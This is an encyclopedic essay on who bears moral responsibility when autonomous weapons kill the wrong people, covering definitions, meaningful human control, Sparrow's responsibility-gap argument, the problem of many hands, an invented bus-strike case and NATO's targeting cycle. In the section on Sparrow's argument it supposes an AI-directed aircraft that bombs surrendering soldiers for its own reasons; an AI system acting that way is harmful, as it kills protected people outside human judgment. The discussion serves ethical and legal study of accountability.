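# Collective responsibility and the problem of many hands in the use of autonomous weapons

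## What autonomous weapons are, and why blame for their errors is disputed

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Engineers, testers, lawyers, officers and operators all shape what it will do, often years apart and in different countries, and most of them control only their own step. When such a weapon kills the wrong people, there may be no individual who did or knew enough to deserve the blame. One proposal is that the armed force that approved and used the weapon controlled it as a whole organization and should answer for the deaths. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether an organization can do either.

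### Weapons that select their own targets

No treaty defines autonomous weapons, but most definitions share a core. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), found that most people use the term for systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A group of governmental experts (GGE) that meets under a United Nations arms convention has provisionally agreed on a similar definition. Its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

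Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends mainly on whether it selects its own target. Many Ukrainian drones fly the last stretch by themselves, which defeats jamming, but a person has picked the target. In a test near Kyiv that WhoWhatWhy reported, the operator locked on to an old Lada before the drone took over and dived. United States policy classes such weapons as semi-autonomous.

A decision-support system is even further from an autonomous weapon, because the software proposes or ranks targets and humans decide whether to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that armed forces already use AI-assisted targeting in Ukraine and used it in the Iran war. In current American practice, the software may detect, identify or prioritize targets, but a human makes the final decision to attack.

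Some weapons that fit the definition of an autonomous weapon are older than the debate about them. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), named two then in service that needed no human approval of the specific target: the Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area looking for a target, and a type of sea mine that releases a torpedo. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, can also fire without a human decision, but it is used only for defense, against objects, and under human supervision. Oimann attributes the current alarm to a combination of features: the machine decides on the attack, searches for targets, is built to kill people, and has learned from data instead of following rules someone wrote.

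In June 2026 a report that an autonomous weapon had killed soldiers became public. According to Small Wars Journal, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck Russian soldiers, with no human choosing whom to hit. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says two or more soldiers died. The account rests on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said of the chosen area that "we know everything will be dead". Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine fields no such weapon. There is better evidence that a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Specialists examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian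 deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the kind and degree of human control over a weapon that counts as morally or legally sufficient. UNIDIR credits the phrase to Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law. The group was responding to the British government, which had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. In a doctrine note, however, the Ministry of Defence held that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that a bare promise of human control excludes very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of the mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon.

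The group therefore set out minimum requirements. The operator "and others responsible for attack planning" need adequate information about what is in the target area, why an object has been identified as a target, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each attack, so a weapon that goes on to make several attacks, each needing fresh judgment, lacks the required control even if a person launched it. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction, a standard that some uses of decision-support systems would also fail.

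The phrase should therefore ensure that each attack involves human judgment and that a human answers for it. Article 36 had individuals in mind, since it feared that machine judgment would move the law away from its basis in "the moral decisions of individual humans". Yet its information requirement spreads the necessary knowledge across an operator and a planning staff, and does not specify whether any one of them must have all of it.

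UNIDIR also found that people who took up the phrase often dropped the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether humans had to control the attack, the weapon or certain functions of the weapon. Some held that a human must make every critical decision. Others thought that sound design and reliable, predictable behaviour could be enough control, without anyone approving each target. On that second view, a designer exercises some of the control long before any attack. The wording remains unsettled. Reaching Critical Will's disarmament archive, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, lists a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the International Committee of the Red Cross kept the older phrase in a November 2026 statement, *Autonomous weapons*.

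### When a person deserves blame

The word "responsible" has several senses, which *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes with an example. A scientist gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison, which kills her colleagues. She is causally responsible for their deaths. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, meaning that it would be fitting to blame or punish her. She also has a role responsibility, the duty to keep the laboratory safe, whether or not anything goes wrong. The dispute about autonomous weapons concerns moral responsibility.

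Philosophers usually require three conditions for blaming an individual. The person must be an agent, able to weigh reasons and decide. They must have had control over what happened. And they must have known what the act might lead to, or been at fault for not knowing. For example, a driver who runs a red light is not excused by ignorance of the rule.

Control is the contested condition. The handbook chapter replaces it with a weaker one, a causal link between the person's decision and the harm, and defends the change with the case of a driver who has epilepsy. He knows he may have a seizure at the wheel but drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. He has no control over the car at the moment of the accident, but most people would still hold him responsible because he knowingly took the risk. If that is right, a commander can be responsible for what a weapon does even without controlling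 it after launch.

These conditions apply to individual responsibility, which a person bears for their own acts and omissions. Joint responsibility is borne together by individuals who did something together without forming a separate group agent. Collective responsibility falls on the group itself, not only on its individual members.

### Sparrow's argument

The best-known blame-based argument against autonomous weapons is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and the AI bombed them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

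1. *Someone must be justly answerable for deaths in war.* To kill people with nobody answering for it is to treat them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. The rules of war also need an addressee, and without one no prosecution is possible. Sparrow allows for accidents. His condition rules out a weapon only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible.
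2. *The programmers are not fairly answerable, unless they were negligent.* They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, in which case the buyer took on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
3. *The commander is not fairly answerable either.* An officer who fires artillery answers for the shells that fall wide. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and the more autonomous the weapon, the less fair the blame.
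4. *The machine is not answerable.* To hold something responsible is to regard it as a fit object of punishment, punishment requires the capacity to suffer, and no machine in prospect suffers in a way that would satisfy a grieving relative.
5. *So it is wrong to use such weapons.* An army could simply decree that the commander will answer, but it would then risk punishing officers for things outside their control.

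Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough that adults do not control him but too immature to be blamed for what he does.

Writers on the subject call the result a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for learning machines in general. It applies to hard cases, in which a weapon does harm and no human acted intentionally or carelessly. It does not cover what Oimann calls easy cases, such as an engineer who programs a weapon to target civilians. Da Silva's *Responsibility gaps* (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that we can attribute to "any person or collection of persons" and the amount that seems due. This definition also allows for harms for which someone can be blamed, but not enough.

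It is unclear how far Sparrow's argument applies in 2026. He granted that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, and a munition that matches shapes against a learned pattern does not have reasons in the way his imagined bomber does. But he also thought a milder form of the problem arises without an autonomous weapon, when a pilot decides to fire based on wrong targeting information from an AI.

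The third premise has drawn the most criticism. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also uses the child soldier example but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the officer who armed the child is responsible for the civilians the child kills. On this view, commanders who deploy an autonomous weapon, like the driver with epilepsy, know what kinds of accident can follow and accept the risk by going ahead. The reply works where the harm was foreseeable, but its defenders concede that a gap may remain where it was not.

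Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Oimann reports, offer another answer. They would judge weapons as we judge bridges, by a required level of reliability. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If it falls in conditions it should have survived, somebody is at fault. If a once-in-a-century storm brings it down, and everyone had reasonably agreed not to build for such storms, the deaths are an accident and perhaps no one is responsible.

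Sparrow's second, third and fourth premises each rule out one candidate for responsibility. His conclusion follows only if there are no other candidates, but he leaves out the armed force itself. He also does not consider whether the programmers and the commander could be jointly responsible for something neither could fairly answer for alone. Oimann includes collective responsibility among the solutions later writers have proposed. That solution would satisfy Sparrow's first premise only if a grieving family could properly accept an organization as the "someone" who answers for the death.

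### The bus on the supply road

In an invented case, an army launches a munition to search a stretch of road for military trucks and attack the first one it finds. It destroys a civilian bus and kills fourteen passengers. Mechanics in that region rebuild old army trucks as country buses, and this was one of them. The army had required in writing that no more than two in a hundred of the munition's attacks hit anything other than a military vehicle. Seven people had a part in what happened.

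| Person | What the person did | What the person knew |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Sorted thousands of aerial photographs by a written guide, which said to classify vehicles by their frame. A few rebuilt buses therefore went under "military truck". Spot checks found the work accurate. | That the pictures would train software to recognize vehicles, but not that the software would guide a weapon. |
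| Designer | Built the recognition software and set how close a match had to be before the munition attacked, so as to meet the army's requirement. | That modified vehicles might confuse the software. The designer listed this in the manual as a known limit. |
| Tester | Ran the 400 trials in the approved plan and recorded six wrong targets, or 1.5 in a hundred. | That the trials included cars, vans and factory-built buses, but no rebuilt ones. The test report listed every type. |
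| Procurement official | Bought the munition because it met the requirement, and turned down a dearer model with a video link that enemy jamming would usually have cut. | The error rate, and that nobody could call the munition back after launch. |
| Legal reviewer | Approved the munition for use only where commanders expected almost no civilian traffic. | The error rate and the warning about modified vehicles, but not that rebuilt buses were common in the region. |
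| Commander | Ordered a forty-minute search of the road after three days of surveillance had shown only military traffic. | The error rate and the lawyer's condition, but not that a village would evacuate by bus that morning. |
| Operator | Entered the area and the time limit, checked them against the list of protected sites and launched. | The order and the checklist. After launch the operator could not see what the munition had found. |

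Each of the seven met the standard of their own job. If the commander had seen the bus and launched anyway, or if the tester had invented the results, ordinary individual blame would be enough. All seven were agents, but each controlled only one step and lacked a fact that mattered. The case is also an example of what philosophers call the problem of many hands, the difficulty or impossibility of holding any individual responsible for a harm to which many people contributed.

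The replies to Sparrow disagree about this case. By the handbook chapter's reasoning, the commander may be to blame, because the commander knew that the munition sometimes hits the wrong vehicle and accepted that risk. By Simpson and Müller's, the munition was as reliable as it had to be, and the fourteen deaths may be an accident for which no one is responsible. Both conclusions depend on the figure of two in a hundred. The commander relied on it to judge the risk acceptable, and it is the reason the deaths might count as an accident rather than a fault. The army chose that figure, and none of the seven did.

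## The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an article about government. The problem is that so many officials contribute to a policy, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson wrote in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that this difficulty exists "even in principle", so finding out more about what each official did may not help.

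### Three models of responsibility

Thompson compared three ways of deciding who answers for what an organization does. Under the hierarchical model, the person highest in the chain of authority is responsible. There is always such a person, but superiors do not fully control their subordinates. Leaders also like to "accept full responsibility" because it cuts the inquiry short and does them little harm, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article. Under the collective model, either everyone in the organization is equally responsible or only the organization itself is. Thompson objected that this treats officials who protested against a policy the same as those who pushed it through.

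Thompson preferred a personal model, in which people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Under the hierarchical model, the commander would answer for the fourteen deaths in the case of the bus on the supply road, or perhaps a general who had never heard of the munition would. Under the collective model, the army would be to blame, or the data labeller would be as much to blame as the general. Applying the personal model means asking what excuse each of the seven people has.

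Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that we excuse officials too easily. One common excuse is that somebody else would have done the same thing, but that person could use the same excuse, so if we accept it once we may have to accept it from everyone. Officials who plead ignorance are still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they did not foresee the particular mistake. Officials who say they had no choice usually had choices they disliked. The procurement official in the bus case could buy either a munition that nobody could call back or a more expensive one whose video link the enemy would usually have jammed, and is responsible for choosing between them.

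*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and co-authors, defines the problem more strictly. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual in it responsible. This definition excludes pure accidents, because the collective is not responsible either, and disasters with one clearly guilty member, however many other people took part. The bus case qualifies only if it is reasonable to hold the army responsible, which is disputed.

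The book also distinguishes five meanings of "responsible", each with its own problem of many hands. Two are forward-looking, namely having the virtue of taking one's responsibilities seriously and having an obligation to see to something. The other three, accountability, blameworthiness and liability, are backward-looking. These three may not occur together in the bus case. The commander can give an account of the order to launch, and the army can pay compensation, while it remains unclear whether anyone deserves blame.

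Van de Poel's illustration is looser than the definition. In Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, van de Poel said that no individual is responsible for all of climate change, but that we are as a group. That is true, but someone who flies every week is responsible for a little of it. People use "many hands" both when no member of a group is responsible and when many members are each slightly responsible, though these are different situations.

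### Three versions of the problem

Sometimes the only problem is that outsiders cannot find out who did what, which is common in war. Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* notes that investigations of combat incidents often fail to pinpoint responsibility, with or without AI. Better records would solve this version of the problem, but they would not settle the bus case, where an investigator could already name all seven people and say exactly what each one did. The case would be harder if hundreds of anonymous contractors had sorted the photographs and nobody had kept the guide they used.

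In other cases we know who did what, but everyone has a valid excuse. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit has described a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members are. The bus case seems to fit. But Thompson's test for ignorance is demanding, and the lawyer may fail it, having read that modified vehicles might confuse the software without asking how many there were in the region. The tester could have pointed out that the trials left out the kind of vehicle the manual warned about. Whether these omissions were faults depends on how much a person must do beyond the job description, and all seven excuses hold if nothing more is required.

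Suppose instead that the lawyer and the tester should both have asked. Each has made a small mistake that conscientious people make fairly often. Fourteen people are dead, and a reprimand for each of the two seems far too little. A responsibility shortfall is the difference between the blame that all the individuals deserve and the blame that the harm seems to call for. Thompson thinks that shortfalls remain in many organizational disasters, even after we have blamed and punished everyone as far as is fair. Pettit calls missing responsibility a "deficit in the accounting books", a phrase Himmelreich quotes in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019).

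The bookkeeping metaphor is questionable. If ten people push a man off a cliff together, each is guilty of murder, and nobody divides the blame by ten. Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total there, so it is not obvious why it should in the bus case. The size of the harm is also a poor guide to how much someone is at fault. A driver who looks away for a second may hit a lamp post or a queue of schoolchildren, and on many views the fault is the same. Braham and van Hees think that philosophers have been too quick to announce shortfalls of this kind. To show that there is one, we would need to find a further wrong that the individual mistakes do not account for, not just compare two small mistakes with fourteen deaths. In the bus case the best candidates are the permitted error rate and the way the army divided the work, since no step included checking the warning in the manual against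 the traffic on the road.

### A bombing with no autonomous weapon

A 2021 paper in Politics, Philosophy and Economics uses a case in which humans make every decision. A dozen pilots set out to bomb a military stronghold in an enemy town. The planners have calculated that a third of a full bomb load per aircraft will destroy the target with the least damage. Because of a typing error on an administrative order, every aircraft carries a full load. The officer who should have checked the order has suddenly fallen ill. Standing orders require pilots to drop everything they carry, and the penalties for disobedience are harsh. Fog hides the town, so no pilot can see the total damage, and enemy jamming prevents them from checking their orders by radio. Thousands of civilians die. The typist is the only person who was clearly careless, if anyone was.

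The paper defends a stricter form of individual responsibility rather than blaming the air force but no one in it. People can do more harm as part of a group than alone, so they owe more care. Those with enough knowledge and authority also have what the paper calls caretaker responsibility, a duty to repair the group's rules and procedures. This would shift attention from the typist to whoever kept a rule that pilots must drop every bomb, or let a safety check depend on one officer's health.

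The same reasoning applies to the army's limit of two wrong targets in a hundred. A commander who launches one munition accepts a small risk. If the army launches three hundred, and the rate of 1.5 in a hundred from the trials holds in the field, it should expect four or five wrong targets, and the chance of none is about one in a hundred. Whoever approved the limit was therefore accepting errors that were nearly certain to happen. The army chose the figure, but particular people must have proposed and signed it, and they should have given it more thought than any single launch requires.

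Those people may be no easier to blame than the other seven. Thompson, who also wants to hold people responsible for the design of organizations, concedes that a design is usually the work of many people over many years. Some have left, some knew about a defect but had no power to fix it, and others had the power but did not know. Thompson proposes that after a disaster, the organization appoint independent and knowledgeable overseers to watch for structural defects and correct them. If they fail, we will know whom to blame next time. As Thompson notes, this creates still more hands. It may well prevent another disaster like the one involving the bus, but it does not identify anyone to blame for that one.

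### How many hands differ from a responsibility gap

The bombing also shows that many hands and the responsibility gap are separate problems. Nothing in the story learns or selects a target, so Sparrow's argument about machines that choose for themselves does not apply. Conversely, an inventor might design, train, test and launch an autonomous weapon alone, and it might kill a family by doing something that no amount of care would have revealed in advance. If Sparrow is right, there would be a responsibility gap even though only one person was involved.

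Himmelreich defines a gap of this kind as a case in which something that can act but cannot bear responsibility does harm, no one is responsible for that harm, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. The inventor's weapon fits this definition, but the twelve pilots do not, because each of them can bear responsibility. The inventor could use a simpler weapon with more predictable behaviour, and the air force could have a second person check orders, but neither remedy would help in the other case.

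An autonomous weapon used by an army can raise both problems at once, and it makes the problem of many hands worse in several ways. One is that it can remove the chance to correct earlier mistakes. In most organizations, people who act later can do this. A pilot in clear weather, for example, might have seen that the town was already in ruins and turned back. But after the operator launched the munition over the supply road, nobody could correct anything. The labeller's decision about how to classify a rebuilt bus, made far from the war and perhaps years before it, was the last human judgment about vehicles of that kind.

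Learned behaviour makes contributions harder to trace. The typing error in the bombing can be found on paper, but nobody wrote an instruction for the munition to attack rebuilt buses. Its behaviour came from thousands of sorted photographs, most of them harmless. Some weapons may also keep learning after deployment and adjust their internal states to changing circumstances, as Miller describes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025). The weapon that attacks then differs somewhat from the one that the tester tried and the lawyer approved.

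Civilian firms add a further difficulty. Suppose a software company employs the designer and a subcontractor employs the labeller. The army can order an officer to explain a decision or repeat a test, but it has only a contract with the company and perhaps none with the subcontractor. The labeller, who did not know there was a weapon, had no reason or means to warn anyone in the army.

### Whether the commander's responsibility is enough

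Several writers think that all this overcomplicates a simple matter, and that whoever decides to use the weapon is responsible. The philosopher Isaac Taylor had found that collective responsibility would be of limited use in filling the responsibility gap. Wood (2024) replied that in almost all cases one or more humans are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it.

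Robillard argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that an autonomous weapon either is a moral agent or is not. If it is, it bears responsibility. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have known, the harm was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard admits that a weapon may do something that matches no contributor's intentions, but attributes this to the blind spots found in every kind of collective action. That seems a good reply to the claim that machines create a new responsibility gap, but it does not solve the problem of many hands, because those blind spots are a large part of the problem. A commenter on Robillard's post raised the related objection that, with so many people between the first programmer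 and the attack, it may be very hard in practice to tell whom to judge.

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, finds the answer in the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among decision-makers at different levels and limits what each may do. On this view, if the weapon operates within that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors are responsible for what it does, not just the commander. But if several people are responsible, we again have to ask how much blame each of them deserves, and whether it is enough.

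Himmelreich gives the most careful account of why commanders are responsible. On this account, an officer controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region therefore does not control whether it bombs one particular target, since in a similar situation it might have bombed something else. But the commander does control whether the weapon is deployed, with some chance of bombing something. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer whose machine picks one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which one dies but is plainly responsible.

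Commanders usually mean well, so Himmelreich adds a second comparison. The head of a mountain rescue service orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The head must answer for taking the risk, and may owe the families an apology, but is blameworthy only if the decision was reckless or negligent. In the case of the bus, the argument therefore shows that the commander must explain the order to launch, and that the families are owed at least that, but not that the commander deserves blame. Nor is the commander the only person who passes the test for control. The lawyer could have refused approval and the procurement official could have refused to buy, and either refusal would have kept this munition from being over the road. Himmelreich avoids such complications by assuming that officers at each level have separate areas of control, and leaves open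 what difference a complex organization makes.

Wood (2026) describes how a responsible commander would use an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. The commander would keep it away from building sites, or send it out at night when no one is working. By choosing the place, time and sensor settings, the commander narrows what the weapon can do until it carries out the commander's will. If it destroys a bulldozer anyway, the commander took that risk knowingly, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing. Wood rules out weapons that learn in the field, and insists that the commander must know the weapon's limits.

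### A commander who trusted a flawed certification

The commander in the bus case relied on the error rate that the army had certified. The army had certified it honestly, but an error rate depends on the traffic as well as on the munition, and the trials had not included rebuilt buses. The rate may have been about right for a road without them. On this road, the danger also depended on whether a rebuilt bus would come along before a real truck, and nobody had told the commander how likely that was.

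Commanders do deserve blame when they ignore a warning. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, discusses Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had mentioned four times in a single mental health screening that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Unlike the bus commander, the unit's leaders had such a warning, but they kept Green on duty, and Schieman holds them partly to blame. Schieman thinks commanders who use autonomous weapons have a similar duty to know what they are sending out.

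It is not clear how much more the commander should have done. The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, raised a similar question about commanders who act on AI recommendations, and found that published Australian doctrine did not yet set a standard for them. The commander had foreseen that the weapon would sometimes hit the wrong target, which Himmelreich considers trivially foreseeable, and had accepted a risk of about the size stated in the certification. But the commander could not foresee that the real risk differed from the stated one. If it is enough to know that something might go wrong, every commander who launches any weapon meets the condition, so it cannot help identify who is at fault.

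Wood's account gives a clearer answer, though not the one Wood wants. The user of the anti-tank weapon is responsible for the attack on the bulldozer because the user knew that the weapon could not recognize bulldozers. But the commander in the bus case did not know that the munition confused rebuilt buses with trucks, and by Wood's standard lacked the competence to control it. Even if an army had its commanders accept the blame in advance, that would not make this commander's decision wrong. If the fault was in what the commander was told, we have to look at the people who supplied the information. The designer, the tester and the lawyer each passed on what their job required, but the warning about modified vehicles never reached the commander.

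## Whether many partial controls add up to meaningful control

Each of the seven people in the bus case had partial control, meaning that they could shape or stop some step towards an attack but could not determine the whole attack. The designer knew that modified vehicles might confuse the munition, and the commander decided where it would fly. Together the seven seem to have had much of what a single careful controller would have needed. Whether their combined control amounts to meaningful human control depends on what such control requires and whether one person must meet every requirement.

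### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, we control an action if the process in us that leads to it can respond to reasons and is our own. People with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to help someone lying in the street and still be unable to go out. Brainwashed people do respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. The paper extends the process to include machines and the people who design and use them, which yields two conditions for meaningful human control.

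They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts those reasons depend on. A correct result meets this condition only if the result would have been different had those facts been different. They describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new pictures very well. It relied on the background, since most of the wolves stood in snow, and would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The munition over the supply road had the same kind of fault, because it tracked vehicle frames, which usually but not always went with military use.

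Several people can meet this condition together. The system may track the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as the operator's, and people can also adapt the surroundings to the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control if the city gives the car its own lane. The lawyer in the bus case did something similar by approving the munition only for places with almost no civilian traffic. The software was meant to tell trucks from ordinary cars, the lawyer's restriction to keep the munition away from most other civilian vehicles, and the surveillance to confirm that the restriction was met. All three safeguards failed in the case of a rebuilt bus on the morning of an evacuation.

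The army might reply that no system is perfect and that this one was reliable enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work by probabilities, and say that we may need to set a reasonable threshold. But they want the system to respond correctly in a great variety of possible situations. The army measured its error rate in trials without rebuilt buses, so that rate was no evidence of how the munition would respond to one.

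The second condition, tracing, is harder to divide among several people. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept that they will answer for the weapon but overestimate it. Together the two groups have the necessary understanding, but no one person has both kinds, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap. In the bus case, the lawyer comes closest to having both, because the lawyer read the warning and signed the approval, but did not know how common rebuilt buses were.

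One person may not need to have both halves of meaningful control. A surgeon may not know the right dose of an anaesthetic, and the anaesthetist could not take out an appendix, but the patient is still well cared for because each knows what the other is looking after and either can stop the operation. One general may also be unable to understand everything that matters. The former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well the operators are trained.

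Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven respond that commanders need better training, but they also let people rely on each other's checks. A pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision avoidance system must make sure before take-off that the system will not interfere with the pilot's duties, or have others inspect it. If the inspectors do this badly, the responsibility may trace back to them. This reasoning seems easy to extend so that several people can satisfy the tracing condition together, as long as they know who is relying on whom and are in touch, which the designer and the commander were not.

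### The targeting cycle

Armed forces divided control over attacks long before autonomous weapons. To study how NATO does this, Ekelhof (2018, *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*) joined exercises and targeting courses and talked to more than fifty practitioners. Member states first decide to intervene and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defenses or supply depots. Six phases follow, which often overlap in practice.

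| Phase | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Political aims become military tasks, with limits on harm to civilians | The commander of the joint force, with the land, sea and air commanders |
| 2. Target development | Staff study the enemy, propose targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets | Analysts and advisers recommend, and the commander approves the list |
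| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match a weapon to each target and estimate the harm to civilians | Specialists recommend |
| 4. Assignment | Each target goes to a particular part of the force | The commander gives final approval |
| 5. Planning and execution | Units plan the mission in detail and carry it out | Unit commanders, planners and crews |
| 6. Assessment | The force examines what the attack achieved and whether it was lawful, and adjusts its objectives | Crews report, and others gather more evidence |

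The second phase can take months. If an attack on an oil refinery hits the wrong point, it may start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant for good, so the planners need someone who understands refineries. Other staff check that the intelligence is still correct, and lawyers and political advisers comment before the commander approves, rejects or suspends the target. By some estimates, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work.

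The crew may have little left to decide. In an article for the ICRC, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot assigned to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot has a file with a description of the target, its coordinates and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. Once the aircraft is within range, its computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or consider the law at any point.

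It is doubtful that this pilot has meaningful control by Article 36's standard, which rules out merely pressing a button on a computer's instruction. But one could argue that the pilot knowingly sends a particular bomb to a particular target, relying on what colleagues have established. Ekelhof thinks this may be the wrong question, and that the important issue is how the military organization ensures control over the important decisions. In practice, such control is "distributed" among people working at different stages.

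### Whether distributed control is enough

Some writers conclude that an armed force can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following the procedures it already has. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that weapons which need no direct human input may be lawful in many situations if the state follows steps like NATO's and humans still decide when and how to use them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) disagree. They give most weight to the last human interaction with the weapon before it uses force, and want operators to have certain exclusive powers of control at that point.

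The F-16 example does not fully support either side. It counts against Amoroso and Tamburrini because the pilot's last interaction with the bomb involves very little judgment, yet few people would call the attack uncontrolled. But it is also a poor precedent for the munition over the supply road. Somebody chose the particular compound that the F-16 attacked, other people checked the choice, and the bomb went where they had agreed to send it. In the bus case, the army made judgments about trucks in general and a stretch of road, but nobody judged the vehicle that the munition hit. Dividing the judgment of a target among twenty people does not give an army control over the attack if none of them considers that target.

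Ekelhof claims less than Roorda, because distributed control is meant to describe how armies work, and we still need a standard for how much control is acceptable. Ekelhof also shows how easily the targeting process breaks down. In past campaigns NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks, and after that, planners tend to react to targets as they appear. A pilot given a target in mid-flight may get too short a briefing to know what kind of target it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control a weapon from far away and long in advance, but they doubt that present procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires.

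The targeting cycle also starts too late to include everyone. Of the seven people in the bus case, only the commander and the operator worked within it. Jayanti and Avin (2024) looked for the earlier decisions in *It Takes a Village* by holding a mock parliamentary inquiry. They interviewed 18 experts about an imaginary British autonomous weapon that kills a civilian during a mission in Egypt, and asked what the experts would need to know before holding anyone accountable. The experts pointed to decisions in every part of the weapon's life, from whether the army needed it to how crews reported its mistakes. Jayanti and Avin think the usual discussion of meaningful human control neglects most of these decisions because it concentrates on the final decision to attack.

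### Making an attack happen and preventing one

The power to prevent a launch is easy to confuse with the power to cause one. If a missile launches only when two officers turn their keys at the same moment, either officer can prevent a launch by doing nothing, but neither can launch the missile alone. If either key were enough, each officer could launch the missile, but neither could stop the other from doing so.

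The two-key arrangement is the best case of partial control. Each officer can veto the launch until the last moment, and both know what turning the keys will do. If they launch at the wrong target, neither is excused by the other's participation, because each could have refused.

In the bus case, the labeller influenced what the munition would classify as a truck, but could not order an attack or knowingly veto one. The procurement official, the lawyer, the commander and the operator each had a veto, but those vetoes ended at launch, before anyone could know that there was a bus for the munition to find. A late veto would not be enough by itself either. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) report in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* that most participants in the debate want human control to be more than being able to abort an attack at the final moment.

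Sometimes a group could have avoided an outcome although none of its members could. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could have done something that was less likely to contribute to it. They describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, Grand Central Station and Café Central, and the friends go to different ones. Together they could have agreed on a place, but neither friend alone had a choice that would have made a missed meeting less likely. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome.

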